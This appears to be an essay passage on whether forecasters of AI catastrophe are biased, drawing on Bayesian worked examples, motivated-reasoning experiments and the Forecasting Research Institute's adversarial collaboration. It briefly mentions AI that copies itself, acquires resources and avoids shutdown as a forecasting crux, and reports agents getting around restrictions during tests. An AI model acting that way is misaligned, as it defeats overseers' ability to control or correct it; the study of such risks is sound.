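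### How two sound forecasters can move apart

Suppose an AI company publishes an alarming report about its own systems. Ada and Ben, the invented forecasters from the earlier examples, use it to judge whether the company's next systems will be hard to control. Before reading the report, Ada puts the chance at 40% and Ben puts it at 10%.

Ada and Ben agree that some AI companies are candid and publish what they find, while others are promotional. A promotional company wants its products to look powerful, so it tends to publish alarming reports when its systems are harmless, but it tends to keep quiet when it has something to hide. Ada and Ben also agree on how often each kind of company would publish an alarming report.

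| | If the next systems will be hard to control | If they won't be |
|---|---|---|
| Candid company | 80% | 20% |
| Promotional company | 30% | 60% |

But Ada is 90% sure that this company is candid, while Ben thinks the chance is 20%. For Ada, the probability of seeing the report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 if the systems will be hard to control, and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24 if they won't. The likelihood ratio is about 3.1, which raises her forecast from 40% to 68%. For Ben, the same calculation gives 0.40 and 0.52, a ratio of 0.77, which lowers his forecast from 10% to 8%.

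The gap between them has doubled from 30 points to 60, although both followed Bayes' rule (prior odds times likelihood ratio). Ada's confidence that the company is candid also slipped from 90% to 89%, while Ben's fell from 20% to 10%. Ben's arithmetic is correct, but to an onlooker he would seem to be in denial, because he read a warning, became less worried and decided that the messenger was dishonest. His initial 20% may have been unreasonable, but we would have to examine the company's record, not his reaction, to find out.

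### The same study with the opposite conclusion

Psychologists usually test for bias by keeping the evidence the same and reversing only its conclusion. In 1979, Charles Lord and colleagues recruited 48 people with strong views on the death penalty, half in favor and half against. The participants rated the methods of invented studies on whether executions deter murder. One version found that executions deterred murder, and another found that murders increased. The methods were identical, but both groups rated the research more highly when they liked the result. In a 2003 variant, Geoffrey Cohen showed people the same welfare policy and changed only which party in Congress he told them supported it. Democrats and Republicans each preferred the policy when they thought their own party supported it.

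Ditto, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 of these matched-information experiments, with 18,815 American participants, to settle a dispute much like the one over AI. Among 951 visitors to a website, Democrats thought the average Republican was more biased than the average Democrat, and Republicans thought the reverse. In the experiments, people on both sides rated information more favorably when it suited them. The average correlation was 0.245, which corresponds to a difference of roughly half a standard deviation. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could be due to chance.

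The effect ranged from almost nothing in some experiments to 0.696 in Cohen's. It was about half as large in the nine unpublished experiments as in the published ones (0.139 against 0.266), so researchers may have been more likely to publish larger effects.

In 2019 Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that these experiments do not measure bias. They argued that it is rational to suspect a study is wrong if it contradicts something you have good reason to believe. The reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto, Clark and colleagues, 2019), grants that prior beliefs should affect what people believe after reading a study. But it denies that people should judge a study's quality solely by whether they agree with it, because then no study could change their minds. For this reason Ditto and colleagues had included experiments that asked people to evaluate the information itself, and left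 out those that asked only for their general opinions afterwards.

The reply is right about the extreme case, but people's priors can also properly affect how much they trust a source. Suppose Ada and Ben had both started out thinking there was a 50% chance that the company was candid. After the alarming report, Ada's figure would be 48% and Ben's 31%. Ben's would fall further because the report surprised him more, and a surprising result is some evidence that something is wrong with the source. This excuse is weaker when readers can check the full methods than when they see only a summary.

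The reply also reports that most laypeople consider such results a sign of bias. That finding shows how people use the word "bias", but not whether the participants made a mistake.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) generalize the objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. Random assignment can isolate the effect of a motive only if nothing else differs between the groups. Reversing a study's conclusion makes it less welcome to some readers, but also more surprising to them. Changing which party supports a policy also gives readers information, since a Democrat who hears that Republicans support a welfare bill may reasonably guess that it contains something she would dislike. In either case, the experiment can't show which difference changed people's judgments.

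Researchers could easily run a matched-information experiment on AI, for example by describing the same chatbot safety test with opposite results. Concerned forecasters would probably think better of the test when the chatbot failed, and skeptics when it passed. Each side could then accuse the other of bias and defend itself by pointing to its prior.

### Messages from which an unbiased reader learns nothing

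The economist Michael Thaler found a way to keep priors out of the result, in an experiment described in *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020). Participants guessed the numerical answers to factual questions. In one question, they read that the American murder rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and had to guess the rate in 2016. They gave their median guess, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

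Each participant then saw a message that the answer was higher than their guess, or that it was lower. The message came at random from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which source had sent the message, and had to say how likely it was to be True News. They had a better chance of winning a $10 bonus if their answers were accurate.

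If Ada guesses 50, she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be above or below 50, so from her point of view True News and Fake News were equally likely to tell her "higher". The message therefore gives her no reason to trust or distrust its source. Her opinions about crime make no difference, because her guess already includes them. People who generally react too little to news, or cling to what they already think, should also trust "higher" and "lower" equally. Only someone who would rather believe one of the two answers has a reason to treat them differently.

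Thaler analyzed the answers of 987 Americans who took part in an experiment in June 2018. Nine of the questions were on political subjects such as refugees, climate change and gun laws. People rated messages favoring their preferred party's position as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages against it, with a standard error of 0.6. The gap was wider among stronger partisans. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, people's trust in the messages was between these two levels. A second experiment a year later, with new participants and hypotheses Thaler registered in advance, confirmed the main results.

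The participants also trusted Fake News about six points more than True News. Thaler's explanation is that people tend to err in the direction of what they want to believe. Someone who wants the answer to be high, for example, tends to guess too high, and Fake News then tells them that the answer is higher still.

The design depends on people reporting their true medians. Suppose Republicans and Democrats both named moderate figures for the murder rate, but Republicans privately thought there was a 54.5% chance that the answer was higher than their figure, and Democrats thought there was a 54.5% chance that it was lower than theirs. Even unbiased readers would then give welcome messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unwelcome ones 45.5%, which would account for the whole gap. Thaler rewarded people for accurate medians and found that those with lopsided beliefs did not drive the results,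 so this probably did not happen. An experiment on AI forecasts would need the same checks.

A similar experiment on AI forecasters would also face a difficulty that Thaler mostly avoided. His experiment jointly tests whether people distort what they read and whether he has correctly guessed what they want to believe. It is fairly easy to guess what party supporters want to believe, but concerned forecasters might welcome alarming news about AI because it vindicates them, or dread it because they expect AI to kill them. If they trusted alarming messages more than reassuring ones, the result would support a charge of bias without showing whether anxiety or group loyalty was the cause.

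### Good news, bad news and rare events

Both charges, as restated earlier, predict unequal responses to good and bad news. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues measure this with a well-known task. Participants estimate their own chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or a serious illness. They then see how common each one is among people like them, and estimate again. The researchers count it as good news if the misfortune is less common than the person estimated, and as bad news if it is more common. Many studies have found that people change their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

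In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that this pattern is a statistical artifact. The task can misclassify news when a person's own risk differs from the average for good reasons. Suppose Cleo, the third invented forecaster, lives on the tenth floor and reasonably takes her odds of a burglary to be half the average person's. She thinks that 40% of people are burgled, so she puts her own chance at 25%. When she learns that the true figure is 30%, she correctly lowers her estimate to 18%. But the researchers count 30% as bad news because it is higher than her original 25%, so Cleo appears to have become more optimistic after bad news.

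Researchers can avoid this mistake by also asking participants about the average risk, but an unbiased person may still look biased. In the next table, Cleo always learns that the average risk is 30%, after estimating it at either 40% or 20%.

| Cleo's odds compared with the average person's | Good news: 30%, not 40% | Bad news: 30%, not 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Her estimate falls by 7.4 points | Her estimate rises by 6.5 points |
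| The same | Falls by 10 | Rises by 10 |
| Double | Falls by 11.0 | Rises by 12.8 |

Cleo follows Bayes' rule throughout, but she looks like an optimist if her risk is below average and like a pessimist if it is above average.

Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, compared people's answers with those required by Bayes' rule, and found no optimistic updating. They also concluded that there was not yet a robust test for it, because every available method had serious weaknesses. If they are right, people should look pessimistic about rare welcome events, and Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* notes that people in the experiments did.

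Garrett and Sharot (2017) disagreed in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, saying that earlier studies had asked about the average risk and still found the bias. Shah and colleagues had demonstrated the artifact with simulated people whose risks were mostly below average, with likelihood ratios averaging 0.70, where 1 means the same odds as the average person. In Garrett and Sharot's own data the average was 1.12, close to the middle row of the table. Garrett and Sharot also compared 32 participants with the Bayesian standard and found larger departures after bad news than after good.

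Garrett and Sharot argued that people appeared pessimistic about welcome events because most events on the list were rare. To demonstrate this, they simulated people who made a random first estimate and then moved a random part of the way towards the correct figure, with no preference for good news. With rare misfortunes, these simulated people looked significantly optimistic in all 1,000 experiments. A random first estimate is usually far above the frequency of a rare event, so estimates had further to move after good news. When the frequencies centered on 50%, only 5% of the simulations showed a difference, which is the normal rate of false alarms.

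The two groups disagree about whether people are optimistic, but both have shown that unbiased people can appear optimistic. The dispute continued after 2017. *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* reports a failed attempt to replicate a 2022 study that had found unequal updating even for events that were neither good nor bad. Tests of how forecasters respond to news about AI catastrophe also risk making unbiased people look optimistic, since most forecasters start with low probabilities.

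Even if the optimism is real, it may not extend to AI. An earlier paper, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), found that the bias held up when people judged risks to themselves, but that different priors could explain it when they judged risks to the population. An AI catastrophe would endanger everyone, so a critic can't assume that findings about personal risk explain why skeptics are calm.

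*An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* draws on an earlier comparison using this task, in which 15 patients with major depression responded more to bad news than 14 healthy people did. If anxiety drives concerned forecasters, they might respond as the patients did, but the comparison is weak support for that prediction because the sample was tiny and depression is not the same as anxiety.

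### How the question changes the reaction

People can also react too much or too little to evidence depending on what the experimenter asks them. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told participants about invented firms, each either good or bad. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average, and a bad firm's by 0, with a lot of random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the chance that the firm was good in one part of the experiment, and predicted its growth the next month in another.

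The correct number is the same for both questions. If a firm has a 50% chance of being good and its price then grows by 100 in a month, the chance that it is good rises to about 62% in the version with the most random variation. The expected growth next month is therefore 0.62 × 100 + 0.38 × 0 = 62.

The participants' answers were quite different, according to a 2022 draft of the paper.

| | Reacted too little | Reacted too much |
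|---|---|---|
| Chance that the firm is good | 61% | 24% |
| Growth next month | 40% | 53% |

When predicting growth, 21% answered 100 or 0, as if they were certain after a single month what kind of firm it was. Another 12% repeated the growth they had just seen. Showing people their own answers about the firm hardly narrowed the gap, but the gap disappeared when the researchers reworded the growth question so that it looked less like the numbers on the screen.

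Arguments about AI involve both kinds of question. Whether current methods lead to systems that nobody can control is a question about the underlying situation, like whether the firm is good. How many serious AI incidents there will be next year is a question about outcomes. If a critic tested skeptics on the first question and concerned forecasters on the second, the skeptics might seem to ignore warnings and the concerned forecasters to panic, even if both groups think the same way. Tests on long series of forecasts can mislead in the same way when the two sides have answered different kinds of question.

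### A talk about AI risk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

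Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at the beginning and end of the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that nobody did much to hinder AI companies. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and the two surveys could be matched for 89 of them. Taking the middle of each range, their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

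| How much they already knew about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One more person, who had heard nothing about the subject before, isn't in the table.

Someone who thinks fear drives concern about AI could say that the talk frightened the newcomers. Kestin and Soares instead see people updating their beliefs, and point out that those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. The results fit both explanations. Newcomers had the most to learn from the talk, but they also had the least practice at spotting flaws in the speaker's argument. A listener swayed by fear would probably feel more confident too.

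The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This ratio compares the observed pattern, in which 29 of the 35 people who moved went up, with an even chance of moving up or down, so it shows that the audience became more worried but doesn't test for bias. A ratio that tested for bias would compare overreaction to a frightening talk with a sensible response to new arguments, and it could easily be close to 1.

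Conservation of expected evidence doesn't settle the matter either. It implies that a rational listener should not expect, before a talk, to leave it more worried on average. But all 89 people heard the same talk, and if its arguments were better than they expected, most of them had good reason to shift in the same direction. For this purpose, their responses are closer to one observation than to 89 independent ones.

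The study also had no comparison group that heard a case against AI risk or heard no talk. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, with a median estimate of around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

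One result bears slightly on the charge against skeptics. Participants' first estimates did not significantly predict whether they would change them, so those who began with low estimates were not noticeably more stubborn. But the most determined skeptics probably did not take part.

### An experiment that could separate bias from learning

An experiment on AI would need to give people both worrying and reassuring evidence. Field's survey randomly assigned short passages to people working in AI, but none of the passages was reassuring. Thaler's design is a better starting point because it doesn't require the researchers to decide how much a piece of evidence ought to change someone's mind.

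Researchers could recruit concerned and skeptical forecasters, using the same 10% and 1% cutoffs as the restated charges. They could ask about facts that bear on the probability of catastrophe, but not about the probability itself, since nobody knows whether the true value is higher or lower than Ada's guess. For example, 1,321 AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave an average probability of 16.2% to extinction or a similar disaster. Participants would guess that number, read that the answer was higher or lower, and judge whether the message was true. Forecasters who follow the subject may remember this figure, so most questions would have to be more obscure.

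If concerned forecasters distort the news, they should trust alarming messages more than reassuring ones, and if skeptics distort it, they should do the reverse. Everyone would also answer questions about other dangers, such as epidemics, and about neutral matters, such as the lengths of rivers. The questions on other dangers would show whether an effect is specific to AI.

The experiment could be fairly small. If the answers vary as much as they did in Thaler's experiment, asking 60 people on each side 12 questions about AI would measure each side's gap to within about four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap of nine points, like the one Thaler found for political subjects.

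A second part could test responses to full reports on AI safety. A computer would pick each report at random from a published list, so nobody could suspect the researchers of choosing it to alarm or reassure participants. Participants would say in advance how far different results should move their forecasts. Both sides would answer identically worded questions about events with probabilities near 50%. A comparison group would read about something unrelated.

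The researchers should keep the reports polite. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that showed people counterarguments tailored to their deeply held views. Mild counterarguments made them less certain, while vitriolic ones pushed them further towards their original position. If a reassuring report on AI called worried people cultists, their failure to change their minds might show only that they disliked the insult.

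The test of messages could turn out in several ways.

| Result on the AI questions | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only concerned forecasters trust alarming messages more | They distort news about AI, and skeptics don't |
| Only skeptics trust reassuring messages more | Skeptics distort news about AI, and concerned forecasters don't |
| Each side trusts the messages that suit it, to the same degree | Both charges are partly right, and neither side is the more reliable reader |
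| Both sides trust alarming messages more | A shared bias, which can't explain why they disagree |
| Neither side shows a gap | Any distortion is smaller than the one Thaler found in politics |

Even if neither side showed a gap, bias could still enter earlier, when people choose what to read. To test for this, the researchers could show participants a list of headlines, half alarming and half reassuring, and record which articles they open.

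## Updates promised in advance: adversarial collaboration and its results

A critic who says that a forecaster underreacted to news needs a standard for how far the forecast should have moved. In most experiments the researchers set this standard, but the forecaster can set it instead. Suppose Ada, the invented forecaster with the high probabilities, says in January that a certain safety result would cut her forecast from 15% to 10%. If the result arrives in June and she still says 15%, she has underreacted by her own standard.

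This also deals with the problem of different priors, because Ada accounts for her own prior and her trust in the source when she names the figure. As in the earlier example of reassuring news, her commitment makes a failure to update much stronger evidence of bias.

### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

Philip Tetlock used this method on political experts long before anyone used it in the debate over AI. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He asked some of them how likely an outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then shows how much the outcome should change their confidence in their own view.

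Say an expert is 80% sure of her view of a shaky government. She thinks it has a 20% chance of collapsing within five years if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is right. If the government collapses, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Her odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to 1.33:1, and her confidence from 80% to 57%. If she then tells Tetlock she is 77% sure, she has lowered her confidence by 3 percentage points instead of the 23 implied by her own estimates.

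Tetlock found that experts who had been right readily became more confident, while those who had been wrong lowered their confidence much less than they should have. He sorted their reasons into types. Some said they were wrong only about the timing and the event was still coming. Others said the event had almost happened. An expert who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost with 49.4% of the vote. Some blamed an outside shock nobody could have foreseen, and some said they had made the right mistake, since it is safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate one.

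People who forecast AI can use all of these excuses. A concerned forecaster whose predicted date has passed can say that the danger is merely late, or that it was right to err on the side of caution. A skeptic who failed to foresee a jump in AI's abilities can call it a freak breakthrough, or say that progress nearly stalled.

Some of the excuses are good. A vote of 49.4% for secession is better evidence for a theory that predicted it than a vote of 20% would have been. Being off on timing is a weaker defense if the forecast had a deadline, because an expert who gives an event a 20% chance within five years has already allowed for uncertainty about timing. Tetlock accepted that a defense could be correct in a particular case. But if close calls are real, both right and wrong forecasters should have had them, and people who had been right hardly ever said that they had nearly been wrong, while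 people who had been wrong often said that history had nearly gone the other way.

### Eleven concerned forecasters and eleven skeptics

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and agree beforehand on what evidence should change each person's view. The Forecasting Research Institute organized one on AI after its 2022 tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed anyone's mind. Readers of the results had suggested that the participants spent too little time on AI, or never heard the best case for worrying about it.

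The new project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The institute published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and the institute expected them to put the chance of extinction above 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

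The participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was strictly defined as either human extinction or a collapse so severe that for a million years the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

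The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over the eight weeks, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one more raised a forecast just to correct a typing error.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave this growing attention as the reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Like Kokotajlo and Lifland's move to later dates, this is some evidence against the anxiety charge, but again nobody had said in advance how much such news should change their forecasts.

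Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs. Another 24% said nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. The failure to converge on AI is therefore only weak evidence that either side was unusually stubborn.

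### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement and found moderate evidence against the first, that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written about itself. For example, both groups said that the skeptics doubt theoretical arguments without real-life examples, and that the concerned think nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe.

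A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned group's arguments omitted the first one on that group's own list, that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of them unlikely. This argument mirrors the skeptics' favorite, that humanity dies out only if many things go wrong, so the skeptics may have missed something important. Three concerned participants and one skeptic said they were dissatisfied with the other group.

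The project also tested the skeptics' response to new arguments more thoroughly than the concerned group's. The institute gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on the subject.

People can summarize an argument without weighing it fairly, so a biased person could have done well in the survey. But doing well makes ignorance a less likely explanation, which leaves bias and honest disagreement.

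### What the answer to a question is worth

The second explanation was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, the participants and the institute thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. The answers to almost all of these would be known by 2030.

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. An event that would change the forecast completely scores low if it almost certainly won't happen, and so does a likely event that wouldn't change the forecast.

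Their example is a forecaster called Alice, who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, in which case her forecast would rise to 28%. Her two possible forecasts must average 20%, so if this doesn't happen her forecast has to fall to

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157, or 15.7%.

The value of information is the amount by which she expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. The institute's figures match the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory, with logarithms to base 10:

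H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This behaves much like p(1 − p), the earlier measure of uncertainty, but gives more weight to changes among very small probabilities, such as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. It would be 0.2575 at 28% and 0.1887 at 15.7%, so on average she expects it to be

0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128.

The value of information is 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.2173 of Alice's uncertainty, so this question is worth about 2% of a perfect answer, which is about as good as the concerned group's best questions.

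The table gives the median answers for five of the questions. The concerned group's median before any of these events was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
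| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

Some questions that people often argue about turned out to be poor cruxes. The median participant on each side would not have changed their forecast at all if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the government required tests of AI systems before release, or if AI became a partisan issue.

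The skeptics' possible updates were bound to look small because their forecasts started so low. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can assign at most a 10% chance to ever raising that forecast to 1%, because a higher chance would imply a current forecast above 0.1%. This limit partly explains why skeptics may seem to critics to expect nothing to change their minds.

### The crux that would close 5% of the gap

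The first question in the table would bring the two sides closest together. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned participant and a skeptic. For the median pair, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Yael and Blake, it would be expected to close about 5% of the gap.

Yael, who is concerned, put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9%, and Blake, a skeptic, put it at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, Yael would go to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael would go to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Yael gave the discovery a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, and the institute combined their estimates into 22%. Weighted by that figure, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the reduction is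 5.35%.

This reduction depends entirely on the 22%. By conservation of expected evidence, Yael can't expect her own forecast to fall, and with her 31.5% the expected gap is still 22.7 points. With Blake's 15% it is 20.9 points. The two forecasts will tend to converge only if Yael has overestimated how soon AI will have these abilities, which would make her less worried. Nearly all the movement would be hers, because Blake's forecast stays near 0.2% either way.

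As far as these questions can show, most of the disagreement about 2100 therefore does not come from different expectations about the next few years. The participants did not say how they would respond if several surprising things happened together, and that might change their forecasts much more than any one of them alone.

### Disagreement about the long run

The third explanation, that the two sides have different expectations about the more distant future, had more support. Both sides thought it likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answer was 2450 among the skeptics and 2045 among the concerned.

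They also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in life satisfaction.

| When the bad outcome would happen | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are medians, so they don't add up exactly, but they make the simplest form of the normalcy-bias charge hard to maintain. People who expect life to go on as before don't usually give a 30% chance to disaster and a 90% chance to machines that can do nearly all mental work. A critic could say that the skeptics had pushed the danger beyond their own lifetimes, where it is less frightening. That would be a new charge, a sort of Maes-Garreau law in reverse, and it would need its own test.

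Several skeptics did not consider themselves complacent. One thought a 1% risk was high, and another thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Disagreement about how to reason

According to the last of the four explanations, the participants disagreed about more than AI. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that other species, such as large mammals, have often died out when humans arrived. Concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which skeptics thought usually turn out to be wrong.

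These differences in priors and standards of evidence are the main alternatives to bias as an explanation for the disagreement, but bias could also have caused them. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that it matters whether concerned forecasters trust long arguments on most subjects or only on this one. If only on this one, their trust might be special pleading for an idea they are attached to.

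Someone else replied that the concerned group may have no choice but to argue from theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while those who expect no break can point to the record. That seems right, so a fair comparison would have to use subjects on which both groups expect a break. The skeptics should be checked on other subjects too. If they reject long theoretical arguments about AI but accept equally long ones about the economy, for example, their standard is less general than they think.

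### Motives, personality and peers

Rosenberg and colleagues say the lack of convergence raises the question of how much people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to put into words, or from motives unrelated to the truth. Their project can't distinguish between these sources, and they don't accuse either side of bias.

They did notice a possible difference in personality, though it wouldn't show which group was right. Skeptics spent longer on each question, met more of their deadlines and answered email more readily, which suggests they may be more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group would be more open to new experience. But nobody gave the participants a personality test, and nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who may have picked up these habits from forecasting.

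Each side's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster came to put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median skeptic would raise their own forecast to 1%, ten times the original. But seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about AI safety researchers would not change their forecasts at all if those researchers halved their estimates. The concerned group would respond more to the other side, with a median forecast of 28% if superforecasters became worried and about 17% if they didn't.

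This looks like group loyalty, but it could also be a sensible use of information. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably learned something that would persuade you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, and one skeptic said it would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. Someone who follows the group should move as soon as they hear that their peers have moved, and stay there even if the reasons turn out to be poor, whereas someone who treats their peers as a source of information should move back in that case.

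The most direct charge of bias came from a superforecaster who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary but had not taken part in the project. He argued that if a group of careful people spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, it probably isn't a good argument, especially when its supporters have reasons to be biased. He suggested that people who work on AI safety have such reasons, because they are among the most important people in history if they are right, and because stories of apocalypse and salvation give a "quasi-religious sense of meaning". He thought the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2% or 3%.

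One reply was that the institute had chosen these superforecasters because they gave low probabilities, so they were not a neutral group. The commenter conceded this but pointed out that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had not been chosen for their skepticism, and the arguments had not persuaded them either. One skeptic who had taken part agreed that the hours of debate had provided some information, since the group could have raised its forecasts by a few points but didn't.

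The reply still weakens the charge. Because the skeptics were chosen for their low forecasts, their refusal to change their minds is weaker evidence of how the arguments would strike an average listener, though being chosen this way doesn't make them biased. The superforecasters also had something to lose, because they had put their low forecasts on record in a contest run by the field's leading researchers. And the argument counts equally against the skeptics, since eleven well-informed concerned people, several with good forecasting records, listened to them for weeks and did not come close to agreeing.

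### Turning the autonomy question into a test

The question on AI's autonomous abilities could test both charges of bias. It asks whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise effective ways of copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation when operating "in the wild". The table shows what four of the participants said, including Yael and Blake.

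| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe: forecast in 2023 | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | Change in odds after a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | × 1.5 |
| Riley (concerned) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 23.9% | × 1.3 |
| Blake (skeptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | × 1.1 |
| Flint (skeptic) | 1% | 1.10% | 1.30% | 1.10% | × 1.2 |

Other people would move further or in a different direction. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, which multiplies the odds by ten. Some concerned participants would become less worried after a yes because evaluators would have caught the problem in time, which is why the concerned group's median did not rise. Each person therefore needs to be held to their own figures, not the group's.

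Each answer would test a different part of the charges.

| | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster who keeps to the stated update | Rises or falls by about the stated amount | Usually falls by a few points |
| Concerned forecaster driven by anxiety | Rises more than stated, or rises after saying that a yes would be reassuring | Doesn't fall, perhaps because the danger is only late |
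| Skeptic who keeps to the stated update | Typically rises to about 1% | Stays near 0.1% |
| Skeptic with normalcy bias | Stays near 0.1% | No test: stays near 0.1% |

The test is better at detecting bias in skeptics if the answer is yes, and in concerned forecasters if it is no. A critic who used it only for questions with one of those answers would probably find bias mainly on one side.

People can partly keep a promise to update, so it helps to measure what share of the promised change took place. Suppose Ben, the invented skeptic, said he would go from 0.1% to 1% if the answer was yes, but he goes to 0.3%. He promised to multiply his odds by ten and multiplied them by three, which is about half the promised change on a logarithmic scale.

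As of October 2026, the institute doesn't appear to have resolved the question or asked the 22 participants to reconsider it. The deadline is four years away. Since 2023, AI systems have become able to complete much longer tasks by themselves, and developers have reported agents that got around restrictions during tests. This evidence is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because evaluators would have to conclude that the best models have all three abilities outside a controlled setting.

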